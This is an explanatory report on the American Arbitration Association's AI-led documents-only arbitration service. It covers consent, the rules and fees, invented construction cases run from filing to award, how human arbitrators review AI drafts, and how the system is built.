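# AI decision-makers in documents-only commercial arbitration: fairness, human oversight and party trust

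## What is documents-only arbitration, and why did AI decision-making start there?

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of a neutral private person, the arbitrator, instead of having a court decide. The arbitrator's written decision is called the award, and a court can enforce it much as it would a judgment. In documents-only arbitration, the arbitrator holds no hearing and decides the case from written submissions and exhibits such as contracts, invoices, emails and photographs.

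Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US body that administers arbitrations, has offered a form of this procedure in which an AI system drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the launch as the first time a major arbitral institution had used an AI tool to generate awards. Bodies in Stockholm, Vienna and China had published guidelines on AI in arbitration but had not used it to generate awards.

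### Where an arbitrator's authority comes from

An arbitrator, unlike a judge, whose power comes from the state, has power over a case only because the parties agreed to it. They usually do so through a clause in a contract signed long before any dispute, but sometimes they sign a separate agreement after one arises. US legislation does not define arbitration closely. Legal scholars told Bloomberg Government for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* that Supreme Court precedents describe a process involving a written contract, consent and private resolution before a neutral third party.

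Because arbitration rests on agreement, the parties can choose an arbitrator who knows building costs, keep the case confidential, or do without a hearing. The use of AI also starts from their agreement. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who choose the service consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. Some parties consent more freely than others. Consumers and employees often accept arbitration in standard terms they had no chance to negotiate, and a small subcontractor who signs a large contractor's form may have little more choice.

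An institution like the AAA administers cases rather than deciding them. It publishes procedural rules, takes in the claim, collects the fees, keeps a roster of arbitrators and replaces one who has a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024), a review of how US state transport departments handle disputes with contractors, notes that the AAA's rules cover case administration in more detail than state arbitration statutes do. The AAA, a not-for-profit organisation founded in 1926, called itself the world's largest private provider of dispute resolution outside the courts in a 2026 press release, *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*.

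Every arbitration also has a seat, the place whose arbitration law governs the procedure and whose courts hear challenges to the award. The choice of seat matters even in a documents-only case, where nobody need go there. If the seat is in England, a losing party can ask the court for permission to appeal on a point of law, unless the parties have excluded that right. The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 provides no general appeal of that kind.

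Courts in any country rarely reopen an arbitration award. The parties agreed to a final decision, and if a judge reheard the merits whenever someone lost, arbitration would only be an expensive step before litigation. A court asked to set aside (in US terms, "vacate") an award therefore looks mainly at whether the process was honest and stayed within what the parties agreed. An award normally stands even if it contains an ordinary mistake about the facts or the meaning of the contract. When AI drafts an award, any error the human arbitrator misses will probably be permanent.

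### Deciding on documents alone

In a documents-only arbitration, the parties argue their cases in writing. The claimant sends a statement of what it wants and why, with its evidence and any legal authority it relies on. The respondent answers in the same form and may bring a claim of its own, and each side may get a chance to reply. The arbitrator reads the file and writes the award. There is no hearing, so the parties don't have to pay for one or find dates when the lawyers, witnesses and arbitrator are all free.

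The procedure suits disputes in which a hearing would cost most of the money at stake, and disputes that depend on what a contract provides. It is not limited to construction. Consumer cases can also be decided this way, under the name "desk arbitration", which JD Supra's *Desk only Arbitration* lists separately in its fee comparison.

The parties in a documents-only arbitration give up live questioning. At a hearing, a lawyer can ask a witness why a document contradicts the witness's statement, then follow up on the answer. The arbitrator can interrupt to ask what an abbreviation on a site log means. On paper, each witness gives one polished account, generally with a lawyer's help, and may never be questioned about an evasion in it. The arbitrator also can't watch the witness, though it is debatable how much a witness's manner reveals. Losing follow-up questions seems more serious, because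 they bring out facts that neither side chose to write down.

So documents-only arbitration suits disputes that can be decided from the file, but works badly when the outcome depends on what someone remembers. The AAA has set roughly the same limit for its AI arbitrator. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" on whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases, and describes the initial caseload as disputes without live witnesses or complex factual issues.

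### How small construction claims arise

In an invented example, a drywall subcontractor has a $300,000 contract on an office refurbishment. Halfway through, the owner decides to move two corridors, and the general contractor's site superintendent tells the crew to build the new walls. The subcontractor bills $38,000 for the extra work. The contract requires a change order, a written amendment that authorises extra work and fixes its price, but nobody signed one, and the general contractor refuses to pay. It also deducts $9,000 from the final invoice (a "back-charge") for labourers it hired to clear away the subcontractor's debris. The job finished three weeks late, and each company blames the other.

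Disputes like the drywall case are common. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Construction Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule* lists payment problems, change orders, project delays and poor workmanship among the common disputes, along with design claims and terminations. Most of the evidence in the drywall case would be on paper: the contract, the revised drawings, the invoices, the daily site logs and the emails. But the superintendent's instruction may have been oral. If it was, and the two companies remember it differently, the outcome of a dispute that looked ideal for documents-only arbitration would depend on evidence the documents can't supply.

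Normally, the subcontractor would file a Demand for Arbitration with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), along with the filing fee and a copy of the contract clause that names the AAA. If the contract had no such clause, the parties would have to file a joint submission. The claim would probably follow the Fast Track, a shortened procedure for two-party construction cases in which no claim or counterclaim exceeds $150,000. Homeowners' disputes with builders have separate rules, and the AAA also offers a construction procedure with fixed time and cost.

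The American Arbitration Association (AAA) charges higher administrative fees for larger claims. The table shows its *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule 2025* (2025) beside its older *Construction Arbitration Fee Schedule* (2017). The two schedules cover different caseloads, so the difference between the columns does not measure inflation, but they give an idea of how large the fees are and how steeply they rise.

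| Amount of claim | Commercial, 2025: initial fee + final fee | Construction, October 2017: initial fee + final fee |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $75,000 | $950 + $825 | $750 + $800 |
| $75,000 to less than $150,000 | $1,975 + $1,425 | $1,750 + $1,250 |
| $150,000 to less than $300,000 | $2,975 + $2,275 | $2,650 + $2,000 |

The commercial fees do not cover lawyers' bills or the arbitrator's pay, which the arbitrator can divide between the parties in the award. The drywall subcontractor, with $47,000 in dispute, would not have to pay for many hours of professional time before winning stopped being worthwhile. The AI-led service charges a flat $2,500 per claim, which includes the human arbitrator's pay.

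### What a language model does

The AI is built around a large language model, a computer program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text and writes one short piece of text at a time, basing each on everything before it. Developers train such models further to follow instructions and to work through a problem in steps before answering. A user can give a model a contract and two hundred pages of correspondence, ask which clause governs extra work, and get a well-written and often correct answer in about a minute.

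The same process can also produce a hallucination, which is content that the system has invented but presents as real. In law, the best-known kind is a made-up court decision. Several US lawyers have faced discipline for citing such decisions, as Bloomberg Government reported, and judges have been criticized for AI-related errors in their own rulings. Readers cannot identify a hallucination by its tone, because the model writes true and false sentences in the same way.

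An invented case is easy to check because anyone can look it up. In a documents-only arbitration, a model can also misstate a real document, which is harder to notice. Suppose the superintendent promised in an email of 4 March to "look into" the price of the new walls, but the model's summary lists this as approval of the price on that date. The email exists and the date is right, so only someone who reads the exhibit will notice the error. Giving a model the actual file makes such errors less likely, though still possible, because it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

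### From sorting papers to writing the award

AI can play a small or large role in arbitration. In the smallest, software sorts exhibits by date and sender and removes duplicates. In a larger role, it might build a chronology, summarise each side's position, and list the issues the arbitrator has to decide. It can go further and analyse those issues and draft an award. In the largest role, it would decide the case with no human arbitrator. The AAA's system covers most of this range. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) lists its functions as summarising pleadings and evidence, identifying claims and defences, building chronologies, helping with legal analysis, and drafting awards.

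AI can influence the outcome of a case before it drafts an award. A chronology of the drywall job that leaves out the superintendent's visit to the site, for example, already weakens the subcontractor's case. The draft award therefore does not cleanly separate assisting from deciding, even though drafting is part of what sets the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) system apart. In the AAA's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, Diana Didia, its chief technology and innovation officer, calls the system "a very muscular co-pilot" that differs from other tools because it reasons through the evidence and drafts an award.

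The list of issues may matter even more. The central issue could be whether the parties signed a change order. They did not, so the subcontractor would lose. It could also be whether the general contractor gave up its right to insist on a signature by ordering the work and watching the crew do it. Many US courts accept arguments of that kind, so the subcontractor may well win. Both are fair descriptions of the file, but an arbitrator who starts from the first would have to think of the second unprompted.

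When an AI drafts the award, the human arbitrator may still sign it but does a different job. Omer Er, a New York arbitration lawyer, observed in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that the arbitrator's task shifts from deciding the case afresh to critically assessing a machine's reasoning.

Descriptions of the AAA's product differ on how much the AI decides. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the American Arbitration Association presents the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, with a human always deciding the outcome. Its rules refer to a preliminary decision by the AI. In *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, the lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) went further and described AI "serving as a finder of fact and law", which overstates its role because the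 human arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft. The wording of the rules seems the most accurate of the three, since a text that sets out who wins, how much and why is a decision in every respect except legal force.

The AAA has not let AI issue binding awards without human involvement. Its closest offering is the Resolution Simulator, a companion product announced in March 2026, which uses the same AI reasoning to produce a non-binding simulated outcome. It is doubtful that a US court would enforce an award made without human involvement.

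### Why small construction cases came first

The AAA's announcement, *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), said the AAA chose construction because it is a high-volume area where speed and efficiency are essential. This explains the demand, but not why AI should be good at the work. The better arguments for that concern the case files.

AI decision-making started with documents-only cases partly because their record is complete, at least in the procedural sense. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit, so there is no hearing evidence for a text-based system to miss. Building projects also produce many documents, and much of the work in a dispute is putting them in order. According to National Law Review, document review, the reconstruction of timelines and repetitive analysis of issues may lend themselves to AI.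 Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), add that these disputes tend to be standardised and to arise under well-developed forms of contract. Disputes over unsigned change orders, for example, have come up many times before.

Past awards are another reason, perhaps the most important one. The AAA had about 1,400 construction cases that arbitrators had decided on documents alone, according to Bates and Torres-Fowler. Other sources usually give a figure of more than 1,500 construction awards, without specifying that all of them were documents-only. The distinction matters because an arbitrator who holds a hearing decides partly on testimony, and the papers may hold only traces of it. In a documents-only case, the file holds everything the arbitrator was entitled to weigh, so a developer can compare a system's answer with a human's on equal terms.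 Law360's contributors call this collection relatively unique and say that finding similar ones is an obstacle to extending the tool.

Cost is another reason to start with small claims, which claimants often don't pursue because doing so is too expensive. A cheaper procedure might let a subcontractor collect a debt it would otherwise write off. A mistake also costs less in a $40,000 case than in a $40 million one, so small cases are a sensible place for an institution to learn. Even Evenchik and colleagues, who were sceptical, allowed that a company might try the system on a small dispute over a specification or contract, preferably one with typed rather than handwritten documents.

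A dispute over a small sum can still be high-stakes for a party. According to the American Arbitration Association, smaller companies and self-represented parties account for nearly 40% of its commercial and construction cases. For a firm with six employees, $47,000 can be the difference between a good year and a bad one, and such a firm is also the least likely to have a lawyer who will spot a faulty summary. The case for starting with small disputes is strong for the institution but weaker for the losing party, because a small award is about as hard to overturn as a large one.

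In January 2026 the AAA promised to extend its service to more industries and higher-value claims. By December 2026 the service was open to two-party commercial disputes as well as construction ones, still on documents alone. Commercial disputes range from unpaid software licences to failed distribution deals. These cases also have a written record, but it is much less clear that they have the shared contract forms and long run of comparable awards found in construction.

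## How does an AI-led case run from filing to award?

The parties to an AI-led case file their claims and upload their evidence on a website, and they communicate with the arbitrator only through that site or by email. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sets out the procedure in its eleven-page *AI Led Arbitration Rules*. The current version took effect on 18 February 2026, replacing one dated 3 November 2025. It was still in use in the autumn, according to Mondaq's comparison of three institutions' approaches to AI, *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). The site is named the Digital Dispute Resolution Center in the rules, but the AAA has since renamed it the AI Arbitrator Platform, according to the AAA's *Release Notes* for its July 2026 software update.

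An invented case shows how the stages fit together. An electrical subcontractor is wiring a warehouse when the general contractor's project manager asks for power to six extra packing machines. The subcontractor installs it and bills $48,000 as a change order. The contractor refuses to pay because the contract requires a written approval before any extra work and nobody signed one. It also demands an $11,000 back-charge for repairing a concrete floor that it believes the electricians' lift cracked. The evidence consists of the contract, the crew's timesheets, photographs of the floor, a repair invoice, and an email in which the project manager wrote "go ahead with the extra feeds, paperwork to follow".

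The table shows the last day for each step if the subcontractor files on Monday 13 July 2026 and nobody asks for more time. The five business days for the parties' feedback are a guess, because the rules don't fix the length of that deadline.

| Stage | Last day | Parties | AI | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 13 July | Subcontractor claims $48,000 and pays $2,500 | – | – |
| Response | 27 July | Contractor agrees to the procedure, counterclaims $11,000 and pays $2,500 | – | – |
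| Claimant's submission | 10 August | Subcontractor argues its case and uploads evidence | Summarises the claim and each document | – |
| Respondent's submission | 24 August | Contractor does the same | Summarises the defence, counterclaim and documents | – |
| Claimant's reply | 8 September | Subcontractor answers on both claims | Summarises the reply | – |
| Respondent's counterclaim reply | 22 September | Contractor answers on the floor only | Summarises the reply | – |
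| Parties' feedback | 29 September | Both comment on the summaries | Produces a case summary, key issues and a timeline | Receives the comments |
| Award | 6 October | Wait | Analyses the issues and drafts the award | Corrects the analyses, revises the draft and signs |

### Opting in

An ordinary AAA arbitration clause brings a dispute to the AAA, but each party then decides whether to accept the AI-led procedure. "No one can force you to do it," Ms Gitman of the AAA said in a webinar reported by Mayer Brown.

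Under rule R-2(c), parties who choose the procedure agree that the AI will make a "preliminary decision". The human arbitrator then checks that decision, changes it where necessary, confirms it and issues the final award. The American Arbitration Association added "revising as needed" in February. In its November text, the arbitrator's job was to review, validate and finalise, which sounds more like certifying a decision than making one. Another rule already let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft, so the amendment created no new power, but it put that power into the sentence to which the parties consent.

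The American Arbitration Association says on its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page that the AI does not decide cases on its own. A small contractor who reads only that page may not realise they are agreeing to a preliminary decision by the AI.

The February text also deals better with respondents who do not reply. Under the November version, the timetable for submissions began once the respondent had answered the claim or the deadline for answering had passed. Read literally, that could have placed a respondent who ignored the notice in an AI-led case. The timetable now starts only after the respondent has agreed to the procedure. If a respondent agrees but never files an answer, the case still proceeds to a decision.

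If the warehouse contractor declines and the contract names the AAA or its rules, the AAA picks one of its standard sets of rules and moves the case to its traditional process. If the contract names neither, the subcontractor would have needed both parties to sign an agreement to arbitrate before it could file.

The rules are less clear about contracts that provided for AI-led arbitration before any dispute arose. They let parties agree in advance to the AI procedure, but they also call for the respondent's consent again after the claim arrives and send the case to the traditional process if it refuses. On a plain reading, a contractor could therefore sign such a clause and still back out. The AAA, which alone has the power to interpret the rules under R-1, might read them differently. The version of the rules in force on the day of filing governs the case, even if the parties signed the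 clause under an earlier version.

### Filing, response and counterclaim

The subcontractor starts by submitting a form with both sides' contact details, a brief overview of the dispute and the amount it wants, along with a copy of the arbitration agreement. Since February, it has also had to confirm on the platform that it agrees to the AI-led procedure. It must then pay $2,500 before the AAA treats the case as properly filed.

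As of July 2026, the platform accepted only monetary claims, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), although the form in the rules has room for a "type of resolution" other than money. The subcontractor can claim its $48,000, but it could not ask for an order that the contractor return equipment left on the site. The same update stopped the software from selecting a binding award by default, which the AAA treated as a defect. Filers now have to choose between a binding and an advisory award themselves.

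The contractor has 10 business days from the filing date to agree, respond briefly and bring any counterclaim. Business days exclude weekends and federal holidays, but not state or local holidays. The contractor may instead wait to bring its counterclaim until its main submission, about a month into the case.

The contractor has to decide whether to plead the $11,000 back-charge for the floor as a counterclaim or only as a defence. A defence can only reduce what the contractor owes, so if the contractor wins on the missing approval and owes nothing, it recovers none of the repair cost. A counterclaim can succeed whatever the outcome of the $48,000 claim, but it costs another $2,500, almost a quarter of the $11,000. The American Arbitration Association's rules include no discount for small amounts. They also have no provision on defences of this kind, so a contractor that wanted to avoid the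 fee would be relying on the human arbitrator to accept the deduction.

The AAA refunds the claimant's $2,500 only if the respondent does not consent to the procedure. For example, a claimant subcontractor that settles a week after the contractor consents gets no refund, though it can try to recover the money in the settlement.

### Rounds of submissions

The subcontractor then has 10 business days to file its case, with its evidence and any legal authority it relies on. The contractor has 10 business days to answer, and the subcontractor has 10 more to reply. Each party may ask for one five-business-day extension in each submission period. The AAA grants longer extensions only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances".

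The November text stopped there, which gave the subcontractor the last word on the contractor's counterclaim. The subcontractor could have used its reply to blame another trade for the cracked floor, and the contractor would have had no right to respond. The February text gives a respondent that has filed a counterclaim a reply too, also due within 10 business days. The contractor may use it only to answer the subcontractor's points about the floor, not to reopen the argument about written approval. The American Arbitration Association announced this change to the platform in January 2026, a month before the current rules took effect.

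The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the parties' submissions, which do not automatically include the papers filed at the start of the case. A party that wants the arbitrator to read one of those papers has to select it again for its submission, a step that someone without a lawyer could easily miss. If the subcontractor uploads the contract on 13 July and neither side selects it afterwards, the arbitrator will have to decide whether a clause in it bars the claim without being able to consider the clause.

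As the parties upload documents, the AI extracts the claims from each side's position statement and summarises every exhibit and legal authority. Each party can check the AI's account of its own material and, according to the American Arbitration Association, edit it. The subcontractor might find that the AI has labelled its timesheets "payroll records" and change the label to show they record hours on the extra circuits. The association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), called the parties the first level of human oversight. At this stage they are the only level, because no arbitrator has yet looked at the file.

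Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, recommends writing for the machine as well as the arbitrator, with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise position statements. This is good advice for any written case, but it also means that a party whose lawyer knows the platform may get a better summary than a party that uploads photographs of a site diary.

If a party files nothing in one of the rounds, the case usually continues. Under changes the American Arbitration Association (AAA) made in January, the software organises whatever has been filed and flags the gaps for the arbitrator. But if the claimant never files its main submission, the AAA closes the case unless the respondent has a counterclaim.

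### The summaries and the parties' feedback

After the last submission, the AI combines the two sides' material. According to the American Arbitration Association, it produces a timeline and summaries of the case, the claims, the parties' positions and the key issues. Since the July update, timeline entries have included fuller descriptions of the evidence and, where applicable, citations to it. Both parties can read and comment on all of this in what the rules call the Parties' Feedback stage.

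The parties could edit the descriptions of their own exhibits, but they can only comment on the summary. The human arbitrator decides what to do about their comments. This makes sense, since each party would otherwise rewrite the case in its own favour, but an error in the summary stays until the arbitrator acts on the complaint.

In the warehouse case, suppose the timeline shows the project manager approving a $48,000 change order on the date of the email. The contractor comments that the email told the crew to go ahead but mentioned no price, which could affect how much the subcontractor recovers. The AI has listed the central issue as whether the parties signed a written approval. The subcontractor asks the arbitrator to add whether the contractor gave up that requirement by ordering the work in an email, since the answer could decide whether the subcontractor recovers anything.

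The rules guarantee the parties less than the web page describes. They entitle the parties to comment on summaries of "their claims, evidence, exhibits, and legal authority", but do not mention a list of issues or a timeline. The AAA could stop showing those to the parties without amending its rules.

Comments also can't introduce new evidence, at least on a natural reading of the rule that confines the decision to the submissions. If the subcontractor now finds a text message in which the project manager accepted the price, it is probably too late to use it. The subcontractor could ask the AAA or the arbitrator to admit the message under R-1, which lets them handle situations the rules don't address, but they don't have to agree.

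A party should also check that the summary exists and is complete. The American Arbitration Association acknowledged in July that the case summary sometimes did not appear after the parties had submitted their documents, and that the case highlights page could wrongly show that a claimant had filed no position statement. It asked users who noticed either fault to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything. An experienced lawyer would probably do so at once, but a subcontractor using the platform for the first time might assume that the arbitrator sees a different screen and not report the fault.

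### How the AI selects the human arbitrator

Under R-7, the AI selects one human arbitrator to review its work from the National Roster, the general list kept by the American Arbitration Association (AAA). In practice the pool may be much smaller. In early December 2026, the AAA's product page showed a panel of 17 named arbitrators for the service, and Dechert describes the arbitrator as someone with special training in the tool. The parties do not receive a list of candidates to rank or strike.

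Throughout the case, the arbitrator must disclose anything that might raise reasonable doubts about their impartiality or independence, including a financial interest in the outcome and past or present relationships with a party or its representatives. To help find conflicts, the system uses the parties' information to draw up a checklist of names, which the parties then review and confirm, according to National Law Review. In the warehouse case, the names might include the owner and the firm that repaired the floor. An arbitrator who regularly represents the repair firm would have to disclose that relationship.

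At this point, the parties have an unusually strong right to object to an arbitrator. They may do so for bias, lack of independence, lack of diligence or good faith, or any other reason that disqualifies an arbitrator under the applicable law. If a party objects, the AAA "will remove" the arbitrator, and the AI appoints another. The rule does not require anyone to decide first whether the objection is sound, and it does not limit the number of objections. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* concludes that the process repeats until the parties accept someone. A contractor that wants to delay payment could therefore keep objecting, although the AAA can stop administering a case for a party that breaks its standards of conduct.

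Accounts differ on when the appointment takes place. National Law Review puts it before the AI produces the case summary, Dechert mentions it after the summary, and Mondaq places it after the parties' feedback. The rules set no date, but they cover appointment after the submissions and feedback and before the award, which fits Mondaq's order best. However, the award is due five business days after the feedback deadline, so an appointment in that window would leave very little time for disclosures, an objection, a replacement and a careful reading of the file. An earlier appointment seems more workable, and the rules allow the AAA to make one.

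### Issue analyses and the draft award

The rules describe the last stage briefly. The AI prepares a draft award, and the human arbitrator reviews it. The software divides the work into more steps. According to the American Arbitration Association, the AI first summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then writes an analysis of each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on these analyses before the AI drafts the award.

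These intermediate steps matter because they involve the arbitrator before the AI reaches a result. In *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), an article by the Scottish law firm Brodies, the human takes control only once a draft decision exists. In the AAA's and Dechert's descriptions, the arbitrator directs the analysis behind the draft. R-3 supports these descriptions because it allows the AAA or the arbitrator to intervene and direct the AI as needed, though it does not require either to do so.

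Arbitrators work through a set of screens called the Award Builder, which the parties cannot open. The arbitrator must give feedback on the key issues before moving on to the amounts. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) found that one fault let arbitrators skip that step and another could feed an unfinished analysis into the determination of the award. It fixed both in the July update. It also fixed a question-and-answer assistant that sometimes gave the same answer about different documents. Its list of known problems still included one fault, which sometimes prevented the system from generating the analysis of a key issue.

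In the warehouse case, the arbitrator accepts the subcontractor's comment and adds the issue of whether the contractor waived the requirement of written approval. The AI then finds that it did, by ordering the work in an email and letting the crew finish. The arbitrator agrees. On price, the AI compares the timesheets with the invoice and finds $48,000 reasonable. It also allows the full $11,000 for the floor. The arbitrator opens the repair invoice and sees that $4,000 of it was for a damaged loading-bay door, which has nothing to do with the electricians. The arbitrator corrects the analysis and has the AI regenerate it.

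The AI's draft now awards the subcontractor $48,000 and the contractor $7,000, so the contractor owes a net $41,000. A draft may also award attorney's fees and divide the arbitration costs. The arbitrator adds that the contractor must reimburse the subcontractor's $2,500 filing cost, which brings the total to $43,500.

The parties have read the AI's summaries, but they do not see its analyses of the issues or the draft award, as the AAA confirms on its product page. The subcontractor will never learn that the AI first charged it for the door. If the arbitrator had missed the mistake, the subcontractor would have found it only in the signed award. There are fairness arguments both for and against showing parties the draft.

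The issue analyses do not appear in the rules. A party that read only the rules would expect a summary, a draft and a review, but would not know that the AI writes a separate analysis of each disputed point. The AAA can also change these steps through a software update, without amending the rules or telling the parties to a pending case.

### Signature, correction and enforcement

The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The award is due within five business days of the feedback deadline. Only the American Arbitration Association (AAA) can extend that deadline, again only in unusual and exceptional circumstances. The rules call for "brief reasoning", so the parties to the warehouse case might get a few paragraphs on the email and the floor. Once the arbitrator signs, the platform notifies the parties, and the award counts as delivered that day. In its June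 2026 statement *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the AAA holds the human arbitrator responsible for the result.

Either party then has 10 business days to request correction of a clerical, typographical or calculation error. The other side has 10 to respond, and the arbitrator has 10 to rule. If the award subtracted $7,000 from $48,000 and arrived at $42,000, the arbitrator could correct it. The subcontractor would probably get no correction if the arbitrator had missed the loading-bay door, because accepting the whole invoice was a decision about the evidence. The November text barred any change to decisions on the claims but did not mention counterclaims. The February text covers both and makes clear that arithmetic can still be corrected.

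If the contractor still doesn't pay, the subcontractor can ask any federal or state court with jurisdiction to enter judgment on the award. By using the rules, both parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify about the case. The parties can request copies of case documents from the platform at their own expense, except those the AAA considers privileged or confidential. The rules don't settle whether the documents they can get could include the AI's draft.

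### Pausing, leaving or choosing an advisory award

Until the award is issued, the parties can agree to pause the case for up to 30 calendar days, or longer if both want to. The AAA encourages them to use the time for mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate but does not decide the dispute. The feedback stage might be a good time for this, since both sides have just read the same account of their dispute.

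Leaving the procedure is harder. A case can leave the platform if both parties agree, if it involves more than two parties, or if the AAA finds that it does not fit. One party cannot withdraw alone. In the warehouse case, the contractor might want to bring in the owner, whose packing machines needed the power, and adding a third party would take the dispute outside the procedure. If the project manager had given the order in conversation rather than by email, the AAA might conclude that the case needs live witnesses, but it would have to notice the problem first. The rules do not set out how a party can ask for removal or who hears the other side. They also do not provide for a refund when a case leaves after the respondent has consented.

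The parties can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory. A human arbitrator still issues it, but neither party may use it as evidence in another arbitration or in court, and no court can enter it as a judgment unless the parties agree otherwise. Two companies that expect to work together again might use an advisory award as a basis for settlement. In July 2026, the AAA offered only the advisory version to parties in California.

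### How far the service has spread

The American Arbitration Association has extended its AI tool from construction to commercial disputes, as it had promised. Andrew Barton, the AAA vice president in charge of the tool, had called it "a platform, not a one-off tool" in Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. The extension seems to have come late in 2026 or attracted little notice. In May, Dechert still expected the tool to reach other, unspecified kinds of dispute, and on 28 October Brodies still described it as a construction service. The rules did not need amending, because they cover all two-party disputes on the platform and do not mention construction.

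Progress on the AAA's other promise, to take larger claims, is harder to assess. Neither the February rules nor the November ones cap the amount in dispute, although Mondaq's article described the service as open only to low-value cases. The AAA can still exclude a large claim by finding that it does not fit the platform, and the flat price may discourage large claims anyway. After the AAA's own costs, $2,500 buys a few hours of a senior construction lawyer's time at most. That might be enough for a dispute involving an email, a floor and a repair invoice, but it would not be enough for one over a year of delay on a hospital project.

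The other limits have hardly moved. The procedure still takes two parties and written evidence only.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Arbitrus, a private service, offers awards made by AI alone. In the warehouse case, its software would decide both the written-approval issue and the floor, and no arbitrator would open the repair invoice. If the subcontractor overlooked the loading-bay door, it would lose $4,000 unless the software caught the mistake. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has argued against this kind of design. In a video quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it predicted that nobody would trust a system in which you "press a button, and two seconds later it gives you the answer". The AAA limits AI-only decisions to its non-binding Resolution Simulator, which it designed for use by a single party (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

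Some Chinese arbitration institutions provide arbitrators with drafting assistants. These differ from the AAA's system mainly in when the arbitrator sees a draft. An arbitrator using an assistant can decide that the email was enough, and only then ask the software to organize the reasons. But an arbitrator who asks for a complete draft first is in much the same position as one on the AAA's platform. Mayer Brown called the AAA the first major institution to use AI to generate awards, but the distinction between generating an award and helping to write one depends partly on how individual arbitrators use their tools.

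JAMS, another large US arbitration provider, offers AI transcription of hearings. A transcription error, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", can do harm, but the people who were in the room can catch it, and the software does not assess who should win. Transcription would be no use in the warehouse case, which has no hearing.

Mondaq's comparison puts the AAA well ahead of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in London, which has issued a guideline but no product. Faegre Drinker's *use of ai in arbitral institutions* ranks the AI Arbitrator among the most advanced uses of AI in dispute resolution. Brodies had not seen any formal use of AI to decide disputes in Britain by October 2026. It saw the AAA's procedure as a possible model for adjudication, the fast statutory process for construction disputes in the UK.

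## How does the AI reach a draft decision, and how reliable is it?

To draft an award in the warehouse case, the AI has to work out what each side claims, match the claims to the exhibits, apply the law the parties have cited and calculate the amount due. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) developed the software for this with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey.

### From past cases to a chain of agents

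According to McKinsey, lawyers and dispute specialists at the AAA annotated more than a thousand past construction cases to create a dataset of arguments, evidence and decisions. The AAA usually puts the collection at more than 1,500 awards, so the experts may have annotated only some of it. QuantumBlack's staff worked with arbitrators to learn how they break down a claim and assess evidence, and wrote what they learned into prompts and agents. A prompt is the written instruction a language model receives along with the material it has to work on. An agent, in a system like this one, is a model with its own prompt that handles one part of the job.

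Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, said in The Verge's February 2026 podcast interview *The surprising case for AI judges* that the agents identify the claims and, for each one, its elements, the evidence that may support it and the relevant law. An element is something a party has to prove to win. For the subcontractor's $48,000, the elements might be that the extra circuits were outside the original contract, that the contractor ordered them, that it either approved them in writing or gave up its right to insist on written approval, and that the price was reasonable. The project manager's email is relevant to the order and the approval, and the timesheets are relevant to the price.

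Dividing the work makes each task smaller and easier to check, but an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If the agent that lists the elements leaves out the waiver argument, the agents after it will analyse a simpler case, which the contractor wins. Small error rates also add up. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right in only about 90% of cases. The parties' feedback and the arbitrator's edits are partly meant to catch such mistakes. Linna and Linna (2025) write in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that in cross-border cases one agent can look for the right court, another can look for the applicable law and another can review the result, but the system still depends on each agent reading ambiguous rules correctly.

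### What "trained on" means

The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI runs on OpenAI's models, as the journalist Lauren Feiner reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, and OpenAI trains its models on an enormous range of general text. When the AAA advertised the AI in October 2025 as "trained on AAA construction awards, not generic legal text", it therefore left out part of the training. Neither Feiner nor the AAA, in its launch announcement, names the model version.

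People use "trained on" to describe three different processes. A developer can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples so that its internal numbers, called weights, change. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and have software find relevant passages in a collection and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Or experts can read the awards and write better instructions for the model.

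Most of the evidence suggests that the AAA adapted its model through prompts and retrieval. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, a March 2026 article based on an interview with its technology chief, Diana Didia, mentions carefully engineered prompts, retrieval-augmented generation and models restricted to defined collections of text. Feiner adds that the draft award refers to AAA handbooks in which arbitrators describe how they evaluate different parts of a case. The law firm Akin, in *International Arbitration* (2026), described the system as "fine-tuned" with expert-labelled examples, but it may only have been paraphrasing the AAA's announcement, which used the word "refined". These accounts don't establish whether the AAA also changed the model's weights.

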